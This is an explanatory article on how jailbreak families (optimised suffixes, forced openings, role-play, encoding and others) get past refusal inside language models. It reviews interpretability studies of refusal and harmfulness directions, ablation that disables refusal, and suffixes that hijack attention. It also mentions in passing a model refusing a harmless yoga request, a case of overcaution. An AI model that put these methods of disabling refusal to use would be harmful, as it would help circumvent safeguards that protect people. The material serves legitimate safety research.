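# How different kinds of jailbreak get past refusal inside language models

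## What are jailbreak families, and what can be measured inside a model?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it to follow instructions and decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. The later training does not erase what the model learned in pretraining, so the model often still has the information it refuses to give. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users were sharing prompts that drew out such information, and researchers have since described dozens of these attacks. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer, have asked what the attacks change inside the model and whether different kinds of attack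 change different things.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Experimenters usually detect refusals crudely, by searching the answer for stock phrases of apology or inability. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran such a search on the answers of 13 open chat models and also had another model, Llama Guard 2, classify each answer as safe or unsafe. They scored refusal and safety separately because a model can stop apologising and still produce nothing harmful, for example when its answer is incoherent.

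*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request P, which developers trained the model to refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′. Wei and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without scoring whether the on-topic answers were correct. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that turn P into P′ in the same kind of way.

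The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as judged by a grader (a person, a word search or another language model). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how much this rate can change for reasons unrelated to the model's safety, such as the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A request that yields a harmful answer one time in a hundred therefore has a 98 per cent chance of yielding at least one in 392 tries. In one published comparison, a method that could choose among 392 sampled answers per request had a reported success rate of 89 per cent, while an optimised suffix with a single answer per request had 31 per cent.

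The grader's mistakes can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose each model gives a harmful answer to half of the requests, and the grader judges about 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. If it mostly misses harmful answers from the first model and mostly raises false alarms on the second, the measured rates of harmful answers can come out at 46 and 60 per cent, as in an example from Chouldechova and colleagues.

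### The main attack families

The interpretability studies draw mainly on six families.

- Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens that a program appends to the request and adjusts piece by piece until an agreeing answer becomes likely. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's internals while it searches, but Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, note that the finished strings often work on other models too.
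- Forced openings instruct the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. A close relative forbids the wording that refusals normally use.
- Persuasive rewriting restates the request with an appeal to authority, evidence, emotion or urgency. In automated rewriting a second language model does the restating and revises its attempt after each failure; PAIR, a widely used method of this kind, often needs fewer than 20 attempts.
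- Encoding and code attacks put the request into a cipher, a puzzle, a programming task or an encoding such as Base64, which writes ordinary text as a string of letters and digits. The model has to recover the meaning before it can answer.
- Role-play attacks ask the model to speak as a character without restrictions, or place the request inside a story.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several harmless-looking steps of a conversation. Many-example prompts, which Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, describe alongside them, fill a single prompt with demonstrations of unsafe answers for the model to continue.

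Other researchers group jailbreaks differently. Giarrusso and colleagues use seven families, including "privilege escalation", where the user claims an administrator's rights, and one that overloads the model with distracting tasks. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, place each attack on two scales, one for how the attacker searches for a prompt and one for the form that carries the request. Under this scheme, PAIR and a nested-fiction attack use the same class of carrier and differ only in the search. *TERM* (2026) tests its proposed defence against seven families, one of which is the entire collection of Wei and colleagues, including both role-play and encoding. Family names therefore describe what happens to the prompt, and attacks may well group differently by how they act inside a model.

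### The first general explanation

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One example is a forced opening, which tells the model to begin its answer with a certain agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so instruction-following training favours obeying it. In ordinary text, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow such a phrase, so once the model has written it, pretraining favours continuing with the answer.

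The second failure is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. The paper's clearest example is Base64. A large model learns the encoding from its pretraining data and can follow instructions written in it, but the safety training examples probably contained nothing so unnatural.

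Their experiments fit both ideas. A forced opening drew on-topic answers from GPT-4 on seven of 32 harmful requests (22 per cent), and replacing the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting reduced that to two (6 per cent). Rules against refusal wording succeeded on eight requests, while an inverted version of the same rules succeeded on none. These counts are small, but they all point the same way. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is that the model better able to read encoded text was also more vulnerable to it. The Base64 attack worked on 34 per cent of the requests with GPT-4 but on only 3 per cent with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the encoded text.

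All of this evidence comes from the models' behaviour. GPT-4 and the other models in the study were closed, and Wei and colleagues write that they could offer only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two ideas a prominent hypothesis, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) again tests mismatched generalisation through behaviour, by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

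When a model answers an encoded request, it may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so without this leading to a refusal. Both explanations are compatible with mismatched generalisation, but they call for different fixes. Telling them apart requires measurements inside the model as well as observations of its behaviour.

### Where researchers look inside a transformer

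Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a long list of numbers, its *residual stream*. The list starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer of the model then makes two additions to it:

after attention = current state + information gathered from this and earlier tokens

next state = after attention + the output of a small network applied to that token alone

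After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A token's state at a given layer is called its *activation*. An activation is a list of numbers, so it is also a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A token's state depends only on that token and the tokens before it, so an attack's position in the prompt limits which tokens it can affect. A role-play introduction placed before the request can change the state of every token in the request. A suffix comes after the request, so it can affect only its own tokens and those that follow.

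Chat models wrap each message in a *chat template*, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Research on jailbreaks often refers to two places in this layout. The *instruction-end position* is the last token of the user's instruction, by which point the model has read everything the user wrote, including any suffix. The *answer-start position* is the stretch of template tokens between the instruction and the answer. These tokens are the same in every conversation with a given model, so any difference between two activations there must come from the earlier text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations at the instruction-end position cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token cluster mainly by whether the model refuses it.

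### What each tool can show

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations alone. If it succeeds on new prompts, those activations contain information about the property, although the rest of the model may not use that information.

A *difference of averages* yields a direction, meaning a vector along which activations vary with the property. The researchers run the model on two groups of prompts, average the activations of each group at one layer and one position, and subtract:

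r = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

r̂ = r / |r|

Here |r| is the length of r, and r̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The *projection* of an activation x on this direction is the number r̂ · x, which gives the position of x along it. A direction found this way is only a candidate, because the subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two groups, including length or topic if the groups are badly matched. Even when the groups are well matched, a single subtraction cannot show whether r tracks harm or refusal, because a well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones.

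Arditi and colleagues dealt with the problem of candidates by testing them. They averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, computed one vector for every layer and every answer-start token, and then used 32 further requests of each kind to pick the vector that changed refusal most effectively while disturbing the model's other behaviour least. That choice relied on two interventions. *Steering* adds a multiple c of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and *ablation* removes whatever component an activation has along the direction:

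steering: x′ = x + c r

ablation: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer (steering) and removed it at every layer (ablation), in both cases across all tokens. If adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model accept harmful ones, the direction causally influences refusal, which no probe could establish.

*Activation patching* is a more local intervention. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. If copying that one state restores a refusal that a jailbreak had prevented, the state contains something the jailbreak had altered.

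Causal results need careful interpretation because pushing activations strongly along a direction can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. If ablating a direction stops refusal, then refusal depends on that direction, but a given jailbreak may work another way. Testing whether the jailbreak works by lowering the projection onto that direction requires measuring the projection with and without the attack, then checking whether restoring its original value also restores refusal.

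### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 7) at the answer-start position, with an average of (5, 6). Two harmless requests give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). The difference is

r = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests have projections of 6.4 and 9.2 on r̂, and the harmless ones have 3.0 and 2.6. The averages are 7.8 and 2.8, and a simple probe could put its threshold halfway between them, at 5.3.

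Suppose a new harmful request has activation (5, 5). Its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, well on the harmful side. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. This is lower than the projection of any harmless request in the example, so ablation does not turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one. Ablation also doesn't change anything at right angles to r̂, so other information in the activation survives.

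Steering instead adds the direction r to an activation. Adding r once to the harmless activation (1, 3) gives (4, 7), and the projection rises from 3 to 8. If the model then refuses the harmless request, the direction influences refusal.

Finally, suppose that a jailbreak version of the new request produces (5, 0). The projection drops from 7 to 3, and the model answers. So far, the drop is only correlated with the answer. A patching experiment would restore (5, 5) in place of (5, 0) during the jailbreak run. If the model then refused, that would show that the change in this state had helped cause it to answer.

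### Three proposed routes

Researchers have used these tools to develop three proposals for how an attack prevents refusal. In the first, the attack suppresses the refusal signal. The model still represents the request as harmful, but the activation along the refusal direction is too weak where the answer begins. Zhao and colleagues report this pattern for certain jailbreaks. In the second, the model does not recognise the request as harmful, so nothing triggers a refusal. In the third, the attack moves the model away from its usual assistant character, towards one that is less likely to refuse.

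These routes are hypotheses, and each makes a testable prediction. If the first is right, the harmfulness projection should be high and the refusal projection low, and adding the refusal direction back should restore refusals. If the second is right, the harmfulness projection itself should be low, and raising it should help restore refusals. If the third is right, the model should shift along some measure of character, and pushing it back towards its default should restore refusals. An attack family may use more than one route. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a role-play attack lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, that PAIR did the reverse, and that a code attack lowered both. The routes might also overlap, since the change of character in a role-play attack could be what weakens the refusal signal.

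If the routes are separate, a model could be well defended on one and exposed on another. The following attack success rates are invented:

| | Role-play attack | Encoding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 20% |

Model A is more robust than Model B against role-play but less robust against encoding. Averaging over both attacks would hide this *rank reversal*, because each model comes out at 35 per cent. Wei and colleagues found a similar reversal in real models. One role-play prompt succeeded on 75 per cent of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, while one combination of simpler attacks succeeded more often with Claude than with GPT-4. Based on the routes, one possible reason for the reversal between Models A and B is that Model A's training protected its assistant character but never taught it to recognise harm in encoded text. Alternatively, Model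 B may simply be bad at decoding, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was with Base64, in which case its 20 per cent reflects a lack of ability and is little evidence about its safety training.

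## How does a model recognise harm and produce a refusal?

The best-known account of refusal began with Arditi and colleagues, who found that in every chat model they examined, a single direction in the residual stream controls whether the model refuses. Later researchers distinguished refusal from an earlier step, in which the model recognises that a request is harmful, and found that refusal itself involves more than one direction.

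### A direction that switches refusal on and off

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The selection method described earlier would produce 160 candidate directions for a model with 32 layers and five answer-start tokens.

Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen direction on new requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. With the direction ablated, they refused much less often and produced unsafe answers. On 100 harmless requests, adding the direction made the models refuse more often. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

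An equivalent change to the model's weights makes the ablation permanent by preventing every layer from writing to the direction. The table gives attack success rates for the modified model on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard test set. The system prompt is the standing instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
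|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Removing the refusal direction made the Qwen models give harmful answers to most requests. Even after the same removal, Llama 2 70B gave very few harmful answers while its system prompt was in place. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that its wording does not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

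The change did little damage elsewhere. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 91.2 to 90.8 per cent on school mathematics problems. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Llama 3 70B dropping from 61.8 to 59.5 per cent. This is perhaps because the test includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

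These experiments show that the direction influences refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", which would fit Gemma's remark about the dangers of yoga. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B refused with prompts they did not refuse. This comparison leaves the same ambiguity if most of the refused prompts are also harmful.

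### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

They first deleted the chat template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction and measured how often the models still refused harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal rate with the tokens | Refusal rate without them |
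|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models processed the whole request in both conditions, so the missing tokens must have contributed to the refusal itself. The models can refuse without them, since all three still refused more than half of the requests. Deleting the tokens also gives the model a format that was rare in its chat training, which may account for some of the drop in refusals.

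This suggested that a model might register harm by the end of the instruction and form its refusal over the template tokens. To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to obtain one group centre and those of accepted harmless requests to obtain another. They then scored the activation h of each remaining request by its cosine with the two centres. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.)

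s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

A positive score places the request with the refused harmful group. The mismatched requests gave the following pattern:

| Request | Nearer group at the instruction-end position | Nearer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

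At the last template token, requests grouped by whether the model refused them in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also examined the two tokens before the instruction-end position and every template token after it. The instruction-end position was the only one where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused both grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

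Llama 3 declined to tell a user how to "sever" their employment with a company, apparently because the verb sounds violent. On this measure, the model represented such requests as harmless but refused them anyway. The harmful requests that the models accepted are harder to interpret, because many came from one dataset, Sorry-Bench, and may differ from the others in topic or severity. The models refused almost everything in two other datasets.

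Fine-tuning can also separate harm recognition from refusal. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, it began to accept new harmful requests, but its harmfulness score at the instruction-end position hardly changed. They also used this score to measure jailbreak prompts and to build a detector called Latent Guard.

They next computed a direction at each position:

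harmfulness direction = centre of harmful requests − centre of harmless requests, at the instruction-end position

refusal direction = centre of refused requests − centre of accepted requests, at the last template token

In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees, so they are clearly far from identical. For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for activations of refused requests and −0.14 for those of accepted requests. These values give only a rough scale because they compare activations with a direction, not two directions with each other.

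Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, at their most effective layers, the refusal direction caused refusals on 100 per cent of requests (layer 11) and the harmfulness direction on 94 per cent (layer 9). The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models use the harmfulness signal when refusing, but the signal is sometimes not enough on its own.

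### The reply inversion task

Since both directions can cause refusal, ordinary steering cannot establish that they represent different things. The harmfulness direction might be a weaker version of the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which recognising harm and refusing make the model output different words.

The researchers give the model a request, then ask whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request about how to "kill the lights" in a room, the correct answer is "No". If a direction represents harm, adding it should change the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding a direction that represents refusal should favour the existing answer, "No".

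The two directions behaved as predicted. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar in Qwen2 and Llama 3 and with differently worded questions.

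Steering provides stronger evidence than the grouping of activations because it tests cause and effect, which grouping cannot. The task also rules out the simpler explanations that the harmfulness direction only encourages agreement or only encourages refusal. In Llama 3, the same direction makes the model decline an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" to a question about harm, and a representation of harm explains both effects.

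Some of the contrast between the two directions might come from where Zhao and colleagues added them. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template. When they added the refusal direction to the instruction tokens alone in Qwen2, it had almost no effect. This closer comparison still suggests that the directions differ, although they no longer move the answers in opposite ways. The models also needed differently worded questions, because small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

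The harmfulness direction is partly an average over different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for several risk categories in Qwen2. For the category of hate, harassment and violence, the harmfulness direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, while the refusal direction averaged 0.89. They then subtracted different harmfulness directions from harmful requests in this category during the inversion task. Subtracting the category's own direction produced "No" on 100 per cent of requests, as did subtracting the one for adult content. The figure was 32 per cent for the political campaigning direction and 52 per cent for the average over all categories. A model can apparently refuse different harms in much the same way even if it recognises them somewhat differently.

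### Is a single refusal direction too simple?

There are two objections to the original account, one about where zero should be on the refusal scale and one about how many refusal directions there are. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) raise the first in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, while keeping the single direction. They point out that ablation sets the projection on the refusal direction to zero, as though zero meant "no refusal". But activations often lie far from zero even on harmless requests. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant sets the point from which to measure refusal.

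Their edit first removes the component along r and then restores the amount typical of harmless requests:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · m) r̂ + αr

Here m is the average activation on harmless requests. Setting α to 0 gives the projection typical of a harmless request, and setting it to 1 gives that of a harmful one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, r was (3, 4) and harmless requests had an average projection of 2.8. Ablation moved the harmful request (5, 5) to (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. The affine edit with α = 0 moves it to (2.48, 1.64), whose projection is 2.8. With α = 1, the edit moves it to (5.48, 5.64), whose projection is 7.8, the average for harmful requests.

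Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on ten models and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than adding the direction, whose effect depends on how much refusal the prompt already evokes. The difference was greatest in an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ordinary ablation made it produce nonsense, while the affine edit left its answers coherent. Control was still imperfect, and in Llama 3 8B the edit worked best with α at about −0.5 and 1.5. For work on jailbreaks, this means that a refusal projection counts as low if it is close to the harmless average, wherever that average lies.

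The objection about the number of refusal directions is more far-reaching. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. The search favours directions that make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when ablated, and penalises directions whose ablation changes answers to harmless requests. These directions disabled refusal about as well as the original ones and lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

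The same method can look for a whole region of directions. A *concept cone* contains every combination of a few basis directions with no negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ ≥ 0 and at least one is positive

With two basis directions at right angles, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, ablating more of the sampled directions had little effect, particularly in small models, so the largest cones fit the definition only loosely. In Gemma 2 2B, performance levelled off at four dimensions.

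A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that responds to many similar pushes. Basis directions at right angles might seem to rule this out, but the later layers of a model can compute one direction from another. When Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the original and ablated it, activations along the original also fell in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions a and b pass if ablating either leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined:

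cos(x, a) = cos(x with b ablated throughout, a), and the same with a and b exchanged

Several directions influenced refusal even when the optimisation penalised directions for failing this test, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, which exceeded the rate for the original direction once four were ablated. Ablating several difference-of-averages directions from different layers brought no such improvement. This is the best evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal process.

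It does not show how many mechanisms there are. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised towards one fixed set of target answers, which they had generated with the original refusal direction, and they note that this may have limited the search. The existence of several directions is also consistent with the finding that removing one can disable refusal. If a refusal requires enough combined activation, losing one large contribution could be enough to prevent it.

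*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. However, steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much.

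### Breaking the direction into features

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer view. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature and each a is its strength. For any token, nearly all the strengths are zero. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used such dictionaries to test whether harm features drive refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

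Yeo and colleagues first took the ten features in each layer closest to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 with the greatest estimated effect on the first word of a refusal. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request and found seven features common to every category in Gemma and ten in Llama. Suppressing the common features disabled refusal more effectively than suppressing the category-specific ones, so they called the common ones refusal features and the others harm features.

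For the main test they multiplied the harm features by −3 and measured how far the refusal features fell at the final template tokens:

suppression = (strength before − strength after) / strength before

| Model | Suppression from harm features | Suppression from random features | Fall in probability of "I", harm features | Fall in probability of "I", random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
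| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The word "I" matters because these models usually begin a refusal with it. Changing the harm features weakened the refusal features by about half and made a refusal less likely to begin, although the random set contained 100 times as many features.

The result supports a causal path from harm to refusal, but some of the suppression may be a direct effect on refusal rather than the result of lost information about harm. Yeo and colleagues took the harm features from a pool they had chosen for its closeness to the refusal direction, so reversing those features also subtracts a component along that direction. Random features do not control for this.

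The refusal direction may also encode a good deal of style. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) relates the direction in a small model to features for hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of these features produces the opening token of the refusal, and the causal effect runs through that token. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the direction mostly carries surface signals of refusing. It also means that a change in tone can change the projection onto the direction.

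### The answer depends on the layer

The directions for harmfulness and refusal are more separate in some layers of the model than in others. Chua and colleagues computed both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine between them was highest around layer 12 and lowest between layers 20 and 28. At layer 27 the two directions were almost at right angles.

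They also computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from prompts and answers were aligned, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular to each other. Around layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. A researcher could therefore reasonably conclude that the model has one safety signal from looking only around layer 12, or two from looking only at layer 27.

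Interventions also tend to work in the middle layers. Yeo and colleagues selected layer 11 as the best source of a refusal direction in the same model, and the strongest steering results in the closely related Llama 3 8B came from layers 9 and 11. The geometric separation between harm and refusal is therefore clearest in later layers than those where steering has the most effect. The middle layers may use the harm signal to set up refusal, so that the two signals overlap there, while later layers keep them apart. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly, but the possibility is a reason for caution about treating a near-zero cosine at one late layer as proof that harm and refusal are separate throughout the model.

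### From recognition to refusal

Taken together, the experiments support a process with two main steps. By the end of the instruction, the model has represented the request as harmful. Over the template tokens, that representation contributes to a refusal signal, which makes the opening words of a refusal likely. The evidence for the individual links is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | Causally shown? |
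|---|---|---|
| Harmful request → harmfulness signal at the instruction-end position | Grouping of mismatched requests | No, correlational |
| Harmfulness direction → answer to a question about harm | Reply inversion task | Yes, in Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B |
| Harmfulness direction → refusal | Steering of harmless requests | Yes, but much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2 than in Llama 3 |
| Harm features → refusal features | Reversal of harm features | Yes, with the reservation about how the features were chosen |
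| Refusal direction → refusal | Ablation and addition in 13 models | Yes, though Llama 2's system prompt preserved much of its safe behaviour |

Particular words can apparently trigger a refusal even when the model does not recognise the request as harmful. The model refused the user who wanted to sever their employment, although such requests fall on the harmless side at the instruction-end position. How the signal normally travels from recognition to refusal is unsettled. Attention must carry it from token to token, but Zhao and colleagues left tracing its path from the instruction-end position to the template tokens for future work.

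## How do suffixes and forced openings stop a refusal from starting?

If a refusal forms at the template tokens, an attack can prevent it by changing the information those tokens receive from the prompt. An optimised suffix is well placed to do this because it sits directly between the request and the template. A forced opening acts slightly later, by setting the first words of the answer. Neither attack disguises the request, so the model can recognise the harm but may still fail to refuse.

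### The refusal signal under a suffix

Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix in the smallest of their 13 models, Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length to control for the effect of appending any text. At the last token before the answer, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random strings. With the suffix, it fell to roughly the level of harmless requests.

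To see where the signal was lost, they looked at *attention heads*. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For any token, a head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. It then writes a mixture to the residual stream:

head's output = sum over tokens of (weight on the token × information read from the token)

Attention weights have a fixed total, so when a suffix gains attention, the rest of the prompt loses it. Suppose the request carries 10 units of refusal signal that a head can read, and the other tokens carry none. With 80 per cent of its attention on the request, the head writes 8 units to the template token. If a suffix reduces that share to 20 per cent, the head writes only 2 units, although the request has not changed.

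In Qwen, Arditi and colleagues projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attended mainly to the request. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contributions to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

This part of the study is correlational, because Arditi and colleagues did not restore the signal or the attention to see whether refusal came back. They also tested only one suffix on one small model, which they list among the study's limitations.

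They also mention a result that seems to contradict theirs: Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes hardly altered a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, as Zhao and colleagues later argued, because a suffix could then weaken the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

### Cutting the path from the suffix to the template

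Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran interventions on a far larger sample. They combined 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B with 741 harmful requests to make almost 900,000 prompts. Each suffix was optimised for one request, but most worked on more than 2 per cent of the others, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this percentage the suffix's *universality*.

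They first used *attention knockout*, which prevents one group of tokens from attending to another at every layer. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked each later part of the conversation in turn from attending to the suffix. The attacks almost always failed when the template tokens were blocked, but only occasionally when the words of the answer were.

The suffix's effect on the template tokens lasts beyond the choice of opening. To test whether the suffix works only by causing an agreeable first word, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that word themselves and repeated the knockout. The attacks still failed nearly every time. When they supplied a whole agreeable opening phrase, the knockout still defeated more than 60 per cent of the attacks for most suffixes.

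The second experiment did the reverse. The researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed. Copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the answer as well made slightly more succeed. The copied outputs mix information from the suffix and the request, so this experiment alone can't show whether the suffix adds something that favours compliance or only displaces information from the request. It does show that a change confined to a few tokens before the answer is usually enough to make a failed attack succeed.

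To measure crowding out, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last template token:

dominance of a part = (contribution of the part · total output) / |total output|²

The dot product counts only the portion of a contribution that points in the same direction as the total, and the scores of all the parts add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (0, 1), the total is (3, 4), with a squared length of 25. The suffix then has a dominance of (9 + 12) / 25 = 0.84, and the request has 4 / 25 = 0.16.

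On 30 harmful requests, they compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text, including random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten demands for an agreeable start. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other additions, and the request contributed very little. The handwritten demands are a known jailbreak, so the comparison suggests that this extreme diversion of attention is typical of optimised suffixes and that forced openings can succeed without it.

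The model can still answer a request that has almost no influence on the template tokens, where a refusal would start. The request remains in the prompt, and the tokens of the answer can attend to it directly.

More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance at layer 20 was 0.55, where 1 would mean both measures rank the suffixes in the same order. The relationship held even among attempts that the model refused, so it is not simply a by-product of successful jailbreaks. Dominance still leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained.

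A final intervention tested whether the attacks rely on strong attention to the user's text. At the template tokens, the researchers ranked the contributions from the user's message by attention weight and reduced the top 1 per cent to a tenth of their size. The procedure used no information about which tokens belonged to the suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
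|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

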